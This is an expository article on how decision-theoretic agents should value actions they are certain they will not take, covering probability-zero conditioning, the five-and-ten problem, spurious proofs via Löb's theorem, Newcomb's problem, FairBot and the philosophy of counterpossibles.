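# How agents should value situations they believe cannot occur

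## Why an agent must evaluate actions it will not take

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. Most theories in the field have the agent ask what would happen under each option and then take the option with the best result. Since the agent takes only one option, it always evaluates actions it will not take. An agent that knows itself well enough can sometimes work out beforehand which actions those are, so it may be certain, or even able to prove, that it will not take an action it is still considering. An action, observation or outcome that the agent has ruled out in this way is an impossible branch. Ordinary logic and probability give such a branch no definite value, so the agent needs a convention for assigning one, and the choice of convention can change what the agent does.

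### Probability zero

The standard account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. The agent gives each state of the world *s* a probability *P(s)*, gives each outcome a number *u* for how much it wants that outcome, and scores an option *a* by the weighted sum

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

A state with probability zero adds nothing to an action's expected value, provided the values involved are finite. (Zero times infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.) Suppose an agent is certain that the moon will not vanish tonight, and a friend offers it a free ticket that pays a million if the moon does vanish. The ticket adds 0 × 1,000,000 = 0. A ticket that costs its holder a million in the same event also adds zero. Economists call such an event null, meaning that the agent never strictly prefers one of two plans that differ only on that event. *Foundations for Structural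 Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) gives this definition, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage.

Some economists dislike this result because an agent that ranks the winning and losing tickets as equals may well choose the losing one. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) point out that the standard theory permits weakly dominated choices, which are never better than some alternative and are worse in at least one state. But this objection applies only to ties, because when two options differ in expected utility, no finite value assigned to an event with probability zero can reverse their order.

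The agent's own actions enter the calculation differently. In evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, the agent scores an action by its expected utility conditional on taking it, *E(U | a)*. The conditional probabilities in that score come from a ratio:

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}.$$

To calculate an action's expected utility, an agent divides by the probability that it will take the action, whereas the probability of the moon's vanishing only multiplied a value. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that an action with probability zero therefore yields 0/0. *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (Pruss, 2026) shows that a perfectly rational agent runs into this problem simply by preferring one action to another. If *E(U | A)*, the expected utility given action A, is greater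 than *E(U | B)*, the agent has no chance of doing B. Then *P(B)* = 0 and *E(U | B)* is undefined, so the agent cannot make the comparison that was supposed to rule out B.

An agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars and is certain that it will take the 5. If the convention for undefined cases gives taking the 10 a value of 0, the agent takes the 5. If the convention gives it a value of 10, the agent takes the 10, and its certainty was misplaced. The finite value assigned to a probability-zero action therefore determines what the agent does, whereas a finite value assigned to a probability-zero state of the moon could not affect its choice.

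The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that a conditional probability can be well defined even when its condition has probability zero and the ratio therefore gives no answer. If a point is picked at random on a line segment, the chance that it lies exactly a quarter or exactly three quarters of the way along is zero. Yet given that it lies at one of those two points, each seems to have a probability of one half.

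Pruss considers a simple solution, which is that real agents are imperfect and always have some small chance of doing the worse thing, so the denominator stays above zero. But someone offered a doughnut or a year of torture may reasonably put the chance of choosing torture at exactly zero. Good's theorem, that more information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational choice (under some independence conditions), is also false of imperfect agents, so its usual reading requires making sense of a perfect one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises what seems a more damaging objection, that a small probability can make a value defined without making it sensible. In its example, an agent will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has a damaged mind and would pay a good deal for a reset, so it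 assigns the best action a low value.

Another tradition holds that a deliberating agent has no beliefs about its present choice. In the philosopher Isaac Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) notes that Savage's version of expected utility builds this into the mathematics by assigning probabilities only to outside states, never to the agent's own acts. This view may fit a person who is undecided, but it is harder to apply to a program that can read the source code that determines what it will do.

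### Programs that can read themselves

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) sets up the problem without any uncertainty, using two deterministic programs. The first, world(), computes a utility and calls the second, agent(), which returns a number representing an action. The agent has the full source code of both. The task is to write agent() so that world() returns the highest possible utility, without knowing in advance which world() will call it.

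The five-and-ten problem is about the simplest case. The agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money:

```
world():
    if agent() = 10, return 10
    if agent() = 5, return 5
```

The better output is 10. But agent() is deterministic and returns one number, so the statement that it returns the other is false in much the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. Slepnev's agent deals with this by searching, up to some length limit, for proofs of sentences of the form "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*". It then takes the action with the highest utility it has found. This is a proof-based agent. In the five-and-ten problem, two suitable proofs are very short because they need only the text of world(). But other sentences of the same form may also have proofs, including "if agent() = 10, then world() = 0". That would be a spurious counterfactual, a provable claim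 about an action that holds only because the agent does not take it.

People rarely have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the 10 and tries to picture taking the 5. The picture may be absurd ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this does no harm because the person still takes the 10. A formal agent can instead take the 5, know that it takes the 5, and have an equally absurd picture of what would follow if it took the 10.

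A commenter called Shmi asked, under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier online version of the same material, why an agent that knows its own action would look at the alternatives at all. Shmi suggested that an agent which sees that its algorithm takes the 10 can stop there. Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on agents of this type, replied that to use the results of examining itself, an agent needs a response ready for each possible result. All but one of those results describe a situation that never happens, and the agent does not know beforehand which one is real. Its responses to the unreal situations are part of the algorithm that produces the real one. This seems right, and it is the main reason the problem remains even when the agent knows itself perfectly.

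### What "if" means

In mathematics, "if A then C" is normally a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and C is false, so it is true whenever A is false. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) gives the example of Bob, who wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The left tap has no label and the right one has a "c", which he takes to mean cold (it means *caldo*, hot). So he turns the left tap and gets cold water. Because he does not turn the right tap, the material conditionals "if Bob turns the right tap, cold water comes out" and "if Bob turns the right tap, hot water comes out" are both true, so they don't help anyone work out which tap he should have turned.

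It works better to use a subjunctive conditional, such as "if Bob *were to* turn the right tap, hot water *would* come out." On the usual account, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, this is true when hot water comes out in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which he turns that tap. Those worlds have the same plumbing as ours. Bonanno quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who held that rational choice requires such conditionals, and the game theorist Robert Aumann, who held that one cannot discuss decisions without asking what would happen if one acted differently.

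Bonanno holds that material conditionals are enough, as long as the agent has not ruled out any available action. The agent tests a conditional about an action against every world it thinks it may be in, and the conditional must give the right outcome in those worlds where the agent takes the action. This is a useful simplification, but it depends entirely on the assumption. If the agent has ruled an action out, it takes that action in none of those worlds, so every conditional about the action passes, whatever the stated outcome.

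A counterpossible is a subjunctive conditional whose antecedent (the "if" part) is impossible. For example, if agent() provably returns 5, then "If agent() were to return 10, world() would return 10" is a counterpossible. The similar-worlds account relies on possible worlds in which the antecedent holds, and here there are none. Vacuists conclude that every counterpossible is trivially true, while non-vacuists hold that some are false, such as "If agent() were to return 10, world() would return 0."

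### Arithmetic, proof and Löb's theorem

A proof-based agent needs a formal system to prove things in. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms specify how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication behave, and they allow proof by induction. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all numbers. It can also express statements about programs. A program is a finite text, and any finite text can be encoded as a number, so "this program stops and outputs 5" can be written as a statement about numbers.

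A proof is also a finite text, a list of lines in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. A sentence is provable if it is the last line of some proof, as 2 + 2 = 4 is. PA can therefore express "P is provable", which logicians write □P. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Adding 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom would make it inconsistent, and because anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, the enlarged system would prove every sentence. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, a system whose only axiom is "every number is even" is consistent but unsound, since 7 is odd.

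PA is sound, so for every sentence P it is true that if PA proves P, then P. One might expect PA to prove this about itself. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only for sentences it already proves. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves "if P is provable then P", then PA proves P:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove 2 + 2 = 5, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", even though that conditional is true. The theorem can also produce proofs of sentences that seem to have nothing supporting them. For example, logicians can write a sentence H that is equivalent, in PA, to "H is provable". PA then proves "if H is provable, then H", so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

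Agents that act on proofs create this kind of link. What agent() returns depends on what it proves, so some sentences about its behaviour can come true because it finds a proof of them. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire describes the theorem as illustrating the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

### Predictors and policies

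More impossible branches appear when something in the world predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box with either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor with a strong record put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

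| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) sets out the case for taking both boxes. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, and in each column taking both pays 1,000 more than taking one. Under causal decision theory, which scores an action by what it would bring about, the agent should therefore take both. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take only one. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever way the agent chooses, taking one box has a conditional expected value of 990,000, compared with 11,000 for taking both.

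In Slepnev's version, the problem is a program and the prediction is another call to agent(), so it cannot be wrong. Two cells of the table, 0 and 1,001,000, are therefore impossible branches that no agent program can reach. A proof-based agent finds short proofs that one box yields 1,000,000 and two boxes yield 1,000, so it takes one box. The column-by-column argument compares each outcome that can occur with one that cannot, and whether that comparison is justified depends on what impossible branches are worth.

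Predictors may also respond to what the agent *would* do in situations that never occur. An agent can handle such predictors by choosing a policy, which is a rule for what to do after every possible observation. Soares and Fallenstein give a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the virus is released will pay, because it would otherwise lose at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

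Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it takes any observation into account. In the blackmail case, that policy is to refuse. The policy's whole benefit comes from how the agent would respond to blackmail, which is odd because having the policy ensures that the agent is never blackmailed.

### Four senses of "cannot occur"

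The examples above are impossible in different senses. Both taking and not taking the ten-dollar bill is a logical contradiction, so the description alone is enough to exclude it. Excluding "agent() returns 10" requires knowing what agent() is. If the source code makes the program return 5, the sentence is provably false of this program, though it could be true of another program in the same place. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people find such problems easy from the outside because they picture swapping in a different agent, which the agent itself cannot do. A program with a limited search may also fail to find the proof that the sentence is false.

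Whether an event has probability zero depends on the agent's beliefs. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which represents all its uncertainty with probabilities, gives every logical truth probability one, so it gives anything provably false probability zero. But an event with probability zero need not be provably false, as the point on the line shows, and the agent may also be wrong about the moon. Theories disagree on how to treat events with probability zero. According to Herrmann and colleagues, Savage's framework requires an agent to rank acts it considers impossible, such as using a coin flip to determine whether there is a nuclear attack, while the framework of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker leaves out anything with probability zero.

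Physical law and the past can also rule out situations, often a combination of an action and an outcome. Sandgren and Williamson describe Simone, who believes that the laws of nature are deterministic. She can bet on a proposition H about the past, to which she gives probability 0.99. She wins a car worth 10,000 dollars if H is true and loses 10 dollars if it is false. But she also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet. Betting is not contradictory, and she need not give it probability zero, but she cannot both bet and win. The usual causal calculation still includes the winning case and values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about 9,900 dollars. Sandgren and Williamson exclude that case and value the bet at −10 dollars.

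Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, challenges a large family of decision theories with similar cases, in which some combinations of act, past and law hold in no possible world. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, explains that the difficulty arises because under deterministic laws any different choice would need either a broken law or a different distant past. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offer two repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds to the account of subjunctive conditionals and so brings counterpossibles into a puzzle about physics.

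The main views on impossible branches differ partly over which of these senses matters. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not take an action takes it at once, but certainty without a proof never triggers the rule. A convention for 0/0 applies to an agent that is certain without proof, so it does not apply to Simone if she gives betting some small probability. Sandgren and Williamson's rule changes the value of Simone's bet but not the advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

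## How a low value for an impossible action can make itself true

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can end up with $5 instead of $10 even though everything it proves is true. It gives a low value to taking the $10, so it takes the $5, which makes the low value correct.

### Slepnev's agent

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* collects every theorem of the form "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*" that it can prove in PA within its length limit, and returns the *a* from the theorem with the largest *u*. Most of these theorems have false antecedents, because agent() returns only one number. Slepnev explains that the method still works because the theorem the agent acts on has a true antecedent. By returning *a*, the agent makes "agent() = *a*" true, and since PA is sound, world() then returns *u*.

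A commenter under the post worked out what protects the agent from spurious theorems about the other actions. Suppose the agent proved both "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get 0". It can't get both amounts, so PA would also prove that the agent does not take the 10. PA would then prove that taking the 10 yields a million, or any other amount. The agent would pick the largest of these and take the 10, which would make PA's theorem false. A sound system never proves a false statement, so if it proves that taking the 10 yields 10, it cannot also prove that taking the 10 yields 0.

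This protection needs a search long enough to find both the genuine proof and the longer proofs that the payoff is a million. An agent loses the protection if it stops searching once it has proved one value for each action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes such an agent, which then takes the action with the highest proved value. Stopping early saves time, but the agent can then act on a spurious value before finding a proof that conflicts with that value.

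### The derivation

*A* is the number that agent() returns, and *U* is the number that world() returns. As before, □P means that PA proves P, and the arrow is the material conditional. Benson-Tilsen derives the failure in nine lines, each a theorem of PA.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 5 → U = 5 | The text of world() |
| 2 | □(A = 5 → U = 5) | PA can check the proof of line 1 |
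| 3* | The agent finds the proof of "A = 5 → U = 5" | The search order |
| 4 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 5) | Trivial |
| 5 | □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10) | agent() returns only one number |
| 6 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0) | A false antecedent makes the conditional true |
| 7* | □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" | The search order |
| 8 | □(A = 5) → A = 5 | The agent compares 5 with 0 |
| 9 | A = 5 | Löb's theorem |

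Lines 4 to 8 work out what follows if PA proves that the agent takes the 5. In that case PA also proves that the agent does not take the 10, and so it proves "if A = 10, then U = 0", along with the same sentence with any other amount in place of 0. If the agent finds the version with 0, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. Line 8 is therefore the implication that if "A = 5" is provable, it is true, which is what Löb's theorem requires, and line 9 drops the supposition. Since PA is sound, the agent takes the 5. The derivation never uses the fact that the other bill is worth 10.

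The starred lines go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". PA can make that step only if it can work out a good deal about the order in which the agent searches. For line 7, any proof that taking the 10 yields 0 must come before every proof that it yields some other amount. Line 3 needs similar information about the 5, because PA cannot rule out that it also proves some lower value for that action. (To rule this out, PA would have to prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem a consistent PA can't do that.)

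If we swap 5 and 10 throughout, the same nine lines seem to show that the agent takes the 10. The two versions cannot both be right, because PA would then prove both A = 5 and A = 10, a contradiction. So for any particular agent, at least one version must fail at a starred line.

Benson-Tilsen's formal model makes it easier to see where. There the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports in one step whether PA proves a given sentence, so any proof that exists is one the agent can find. For each action the agent has a list of possible utilities. It asks the oracle about them in order and records the first one that the oracle confirms. Suppose each list begins with the true utility. The oracle confirms 5 for taking the 5 and 10 for taking the 10, since the text of world() proves both, and the agent takes the 10. Now suppose the list for taking the 10 begins with 0 instead.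 The derivation goes through and the agent takes the 5. The swapped version fails on this agent because it would need the agent to record 0 for taking the 5, and the list for that action still begins with 5. The two agents share their axioms, their world and their rule for choosing, and differ only in which question comes first. (Benson-Tilsen goes on to prove a general theorem about how these first entries, which act as default values, determine the action.)

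Demski and Garrabrant give a version that does not depend on the search order. Their agent looks for proofs of "if A = 5 then U = *x*, and if A = 10 then U = *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". If PA proves P, a long enough search finds a proof that favours the 5, so the agent takes the 5, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, and the agent takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because only a proof in favour of the 5 can change what this agent does. If the agent instead searches from the shortest proof upwards and acts on the first one it finds, it takes the 10.

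### Why nothing corrects the error

A person who wrongly believes that a restaurant is bad can find out by eating there. But the agent could refute "if I take the 10, I get 0" only by taking the 10, and it takes the 5 because of that sentence. As long as it takes the 5, the sentence is true as a material conditional. More thinking doesn't help either, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because a longer proof would still prove the same sentence.

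The problem also affects agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. A commenter under Slepnev's post imagined a world that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that gets its probabilities for logical statements from a separate function. The function assigns 99 per cent to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and 99 per cent to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, and both statements are then true. The commenter had once hoped to grade such functions by how much probability they gave to false statements. This function would get a good grade even though it leads the agent to get 5 instead of 1,000.

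Correct and complete reasoning is not enough either. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) considers a proof system for Newcomb's problem that eventually lists every valid sentence but happens to begin with "if I take one box, I get 0" and "if I take both, I get 1,000". An agent that acts on these two sentences takes both boxes and gets 1,000 when it could have had a million, and both sentences are true because it acted on them. Nesov concludes that the proof system must also be "natural" in some sense, so that genuine arguments come before spurious ones, but nobody had a definition of "natural" to put into the program.

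### Proofs supplied by an adversary

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten agents of this kind. Slepnev then built an example in which another program uses one deliberately, posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid:

```
world():
    if agent(Q()) = 1, return 5
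    otherwise, return 10

agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that action a is best, return a
    otherwise, find an answer some other way
```

"Action *a* is best" here means that if the agent returns *a*, world() returns some *u*, and if the agent returns anything else, world() returns at most *u*. Q is a program that produces the proof. Slepnev needs it because the proof has to describe how the agent responds to that same proof. No proof is long enough to contain itself, but a program can refer to its own source code.

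Let X be the sentence "action 1 is best, with a utility of 5". Q searches all possible proofs for a proof of X, ignoring all others, and returns one if it finds it. If PA proves X, then Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and returns 1, and world() returns 5. X is then true, because its claim about what would happen if the agent returned anything else has a false antecedent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it also proves X. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets 5, though any other action would have got it 10.

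The agent has made no mistake in checking. In a comment, Nesov attributed the problem to Q rejecting honest proofs and the agent taking seriously whatever Q finds. An adviser who passes on only valid proofs can therefore lead this agent to take a bad action. This seems a serious problem for any design in which one program searches for arguments and another only verifies them, at least when the arguments are about what the verifier will do.

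A proof searcher can also turn out this way by accident. Suppose world() runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A non-spurious proof that action 2 is best has to work through the calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it can skip the calculation by showing that the agent never reaches that branch. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ends in 0 rather than 10, the same searcher may choose the right action for a spurious reason, so good test results would not show that the searcher is safe.

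In a comment on the same post, orthonormal asked whether the world could be written so that, even without Q, an agent that checks proofs in order of length would find a chosen spurious proof first. Slepnev did not know. Another commenter, gRR, proposed several constructions, but the discussion did not settle the question.

### Limiting the length of proofs

The derivation assumes that the agent finds certain proofs, so one remedy is to stop the search early, as Slepnev's 2010 agent does with a length limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev objects that this limit is a "magic constant" that can't be worked out from world() alone. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the honest proofs in any world that is at all complicated. Removing the limit makes things worse for an agent that acts on the first values it finds, because it may find a spurious value before the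 honest one. In a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev explains that the main reason for introducing the oracle was to remove the arbitrary limit.

Nesov shows how to choose a limit when one knows enough about the problem. Suppose the proofs of the correct values have length at most *L*, and the agent searches proofs in order of length, so it decides by the time it has checked all those up to length *L*. A spurious value can affect its decision only if that value has a proof no longer than *L*. But combining that proof with the proof of the correct value gives a proof, a little longer than 2*L*, that the agent does not take the action. Nesov therefore has the agent apply the chicken rule (if it proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once) to all proofs up to that greater length. If PA is sound, the agent never finds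 such a proof, so no spurious value has a proof of length *L* or less.

The drawback is that the designer has to know *L*. The commenter endoself pointed out that *L* might depend on the limit, since the limit is part of the agent's code and the proofs may be about the agent. Nesov replied that this does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where the honest proofs don't involve the agent's code, but agreed that it could happen elsewhere. In that case, the designer needs an upper bound on *L* that still holds after the limit is raised.

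One might still hope that Löb's theorem fails for an agent that considers only short proofs, since the theorem concerns proofs of any length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that it has a bounded form. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p(k)* be a sentence about the number *k*, such as a sentence about an agent whose limit is *k*. Suppose PA proves

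$$\text{for all } k,\quad \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k),$$

where *f(k)* is a length limit that grows quickly enough with *k*. Then there is some threshold beyond which PA proves *p(k)* for every *k*. The growth condition is mild. In a proof system designed for easy checking, *f(k)* probably only has to outgrow the logarithm of *k*, so a limit of *k* characters is more than enough.

Critch's main example is a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. FairBot can read its opponent's source code, and it searches for a proof, of length up to *k*, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the bounded theorem implies that both programs cooperate whenever *k* is large enough, because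 a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them do so. One might expect both to defect instead, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none of them initially gave the right answer with a valid argument.

The same argument applies to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. Suppose the agent searches only proofs of up to *k* characters, and let *p(k)* be the sentence "if this agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If *p(k)* has a proof within the limit, the agent finds a proof that favours the 5 and takes the 5, so *p(k)* is true. The bounded theorem then gives *p(k)* for every large enough *k*. Taking the 10 would in fact yield 10 and make *p(k)* false, so for every such *k* the agent takes the 5. A length limit therefore prevents this mistake only if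 it is small, and a small limit also keeps the agent from proving useful things about harder worlds.

### Distrusting some proofs

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem relies on the fact that the agent does not take the 10. It seems natural to tell the agent to ignore conditionals proved this way. A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* made this precise by suggesting that the agent distrust "if P then Q" whenever the shortest proof of "not P", or of Q, is shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional.

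Slepnev replied that altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others can defeat the test and bring back the Löbian trap. Two formal systems can prove the same theorems but differ in which proofs are short, so a test based on length depends on details unrelated to the decision. Any argument that the agent behaves well would have to rely on those details, and Slepnev said that nobody knew how to reason about them formally. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a counterexample to the related conjecture that shorter proofs mark the real counterfactuals.

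The same commenter suggested trusting a conditional if one can prove it without looking at the agent's code. This works in the five-and-ten problem, where world() determines what each bill is worth. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar fix, in which the agent works out what world() would return for an arbitrary program in its place, and agrees that it gives correct values when the payoff depends only on what that program returns. But an agent using this fix loses one of the main attractions of proof-based agents, the ability to recognize that a different program returns the same output as its own. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a program that looks different from agent() but provably returns the same number. The agent needs its own code to prove that the two programs return the same number, and it needs that proof to see that taking one box goes with a full box. If it treats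 its own output as a placeholder, it sees no connection between its choice and the prediction.

Another suggestion was to assume that the agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev objected that if the agent and the predictor's copy of it use the same source of randomness, whoever set up the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If they use separate sources, a random slip by the agent carries no information about the prediction, and the agent must again work out logically how its action and the prediction are related. Demski and Garrabrant add that the spurious proof often still works when the agent is uncertain about its situation. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can carry out the whole proof on the assumption that it does.

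### Logics without Löb's theorem

A more radical approach is to change the agent's reasoning so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for formal logics of knowledge and belief. In such a logic, □P can mean that the agent believes P, and Löb's theorem becomes the claim that an agent which believes "if I believe P, then P" also believes P. The theorem follows from four conditions:

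- The agent can form sentences about its own beliefs that refer to themselves.
- If it believes P and believes "if P then Q", it believes Q.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P. Logicians call this positive introspection.

Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences. The usual logic of belief has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true", because the antecedent is false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction. Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the weaker requirement that the agent believes P only if, as far as it can tell, it might know P.

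Dropping positive introspection seems to work better as a repair for belief than for knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know D. This proves D, so by the rule the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. The argument is a form of the knower paradox. It does not use positive introspection, so dropping introspection does not block it.

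It is also unclear how a proof-based agent could use the repair. For such an agent, □P means that PA proves P, and positive introspection holds because PA can check any proof and so prove that the proof exists. To drop positive introspection, a designer would have to replace PA with a different kind of reasoning. Ahrenbach presents the new logics as a model of agents with imperfect information about the outside world, and as a complement to Critch's work on programs that reason by proof. It is not yet known whether agents built on these logics would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, as FairBot does with the help of Löb's theorem.

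Even where the repair succeeds, it blocks only one way for an agent to become certain of its own action. An agent that uses one of these logics may still come to believe, for other reasons, that it will take the 5. Because it believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, it will then believe both "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get a million".

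## The view that impossible cases have no value to compare

The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem rely on material conditionals. Replacing these with subjunctive ones ("if I *were to* take the 10") doesn't fix the problem if vacuism is right, because subjunctive conditionals are also all true when the antecedent is impossible. One response is to accept this and conclude that an impossible action has no value to compare with the others. Its defenders can add that a deliberating agent doesn't need such a value, because it has not yet ruled out any of its options. The first part of this view comes from philosophers of language and the second from decision theorists.

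### Conditionals with no worlds to test them

When a conditional's antecedent is impossible, there are no similar worlds in which to check the consequent. Lewis (1973) counts the conditional as true, much as "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs" is true if Oxford has no dolphins. Stalnaker (1968) gets the same result by adding an "absurd world" in which every sentence is true.

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles*. (He is not the Williamson of Sandgren and Williamson.) He uses "impossible" for what could not have been so, regardless of what anyone knows. We know that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless, and then there would have been no science. So "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" is false and is not a counterpossible.

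A person who is certain she will take the 5 can still talk sensibly about taking the 10, because there is a possible world in which she takes it. But if agent() is a fixed program with no input, what it returns is a fact of arithmetic, so if it returns 5, there is no possible world in which it returns 10. There is a possible world in which the computer running the program prints 10 because of a faulty chip, but the fault would not affect a predictor's copy of the program, so the consequences could differ from those of a different choice.

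### Williamson's case for vacuism

Williamson's first argument is that the standard theory is simple and that its simplest form already implies vacuism. Write |A| for the set of possible worlds where A is true. Only those worlds should matter to what would be so if A were so. Whether "if A were so, C would be so" is true then depends on |A| and on the part of |A| where C is also true:

$$|\text{if A were so, C would be so}| = f(|A|,\ |A| \cap |C|).$$

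If A is impossible, there are no possible worlds where A and C are both true, and none where A is true and C is false. This holds for any C, so all conditionals of the form "If A were so, C would be so" with an impossible A (counterpossibles) have the same truth value. "If A were so, A would be so" is surely true, so they are all true.

A second argument uses substitution. Suppose that replacing a conditional's antecedent with a necessarily equivalent one never changes whether the conditional is true. If agent() returns 5, "agent() returns 10" is impossible, and so is "agent() returns 10 and world() returns 0". The two sentences are necessarily equivalent because neither is true in any possible world. If the second were true, world() would return 0. By substitution, if agent() were to return 10, world() would return 0. The same argument works for any other payoff. Non-vacuists usually resist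 it by adding impossible worlds, where one sentence can be true and the other false.

Williamson also wants to keep a link between conditionals and necessity: if A cannot be true without C, then if A were true, C would be true. An impossible A cannot be true, so it cannot be true without C, whatever C is. Williamson uses this link to explain how people know what is possible. They suppose something is true and see whether a contradiction follows, which takes no faculty beyond the one they use for everyday conditionals.

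His best evidence comes from mathematics. If there were a largest prime *p*, the product of all the whole numbers up to *p*, plus 1, would be prime, because no prime up to *p* divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than *p*. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that there is no largest prime. A theory that made either conditional false would invalidate a good proof. This seems a strong argument that many counterpossibles are true, including some with contradictory consequents. It is a weaker argument that all of them are true, since the proof needs only the conditionals that its steps support.

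### Why some counterpossibles seem false

The philosopher Daniel Nolan offered a well-known counterexample. Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems plain that if he had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and that "they would have cared" is false.

Williamson's explanation is that people who accept "if A were so, C would be so" reject "if A were so, C would not be so" as a rule of thumb. The rule is reliable when A is possible, which it usually is, but fails when A is impossible, because both conditionals are then true. People make the same mistake about the Oxford dolphins. They accept that every dolphin in Oxford lacks arms and legs, and so reject the claim that every dolphin there has them, although both are true if Oxford has no dolphins.

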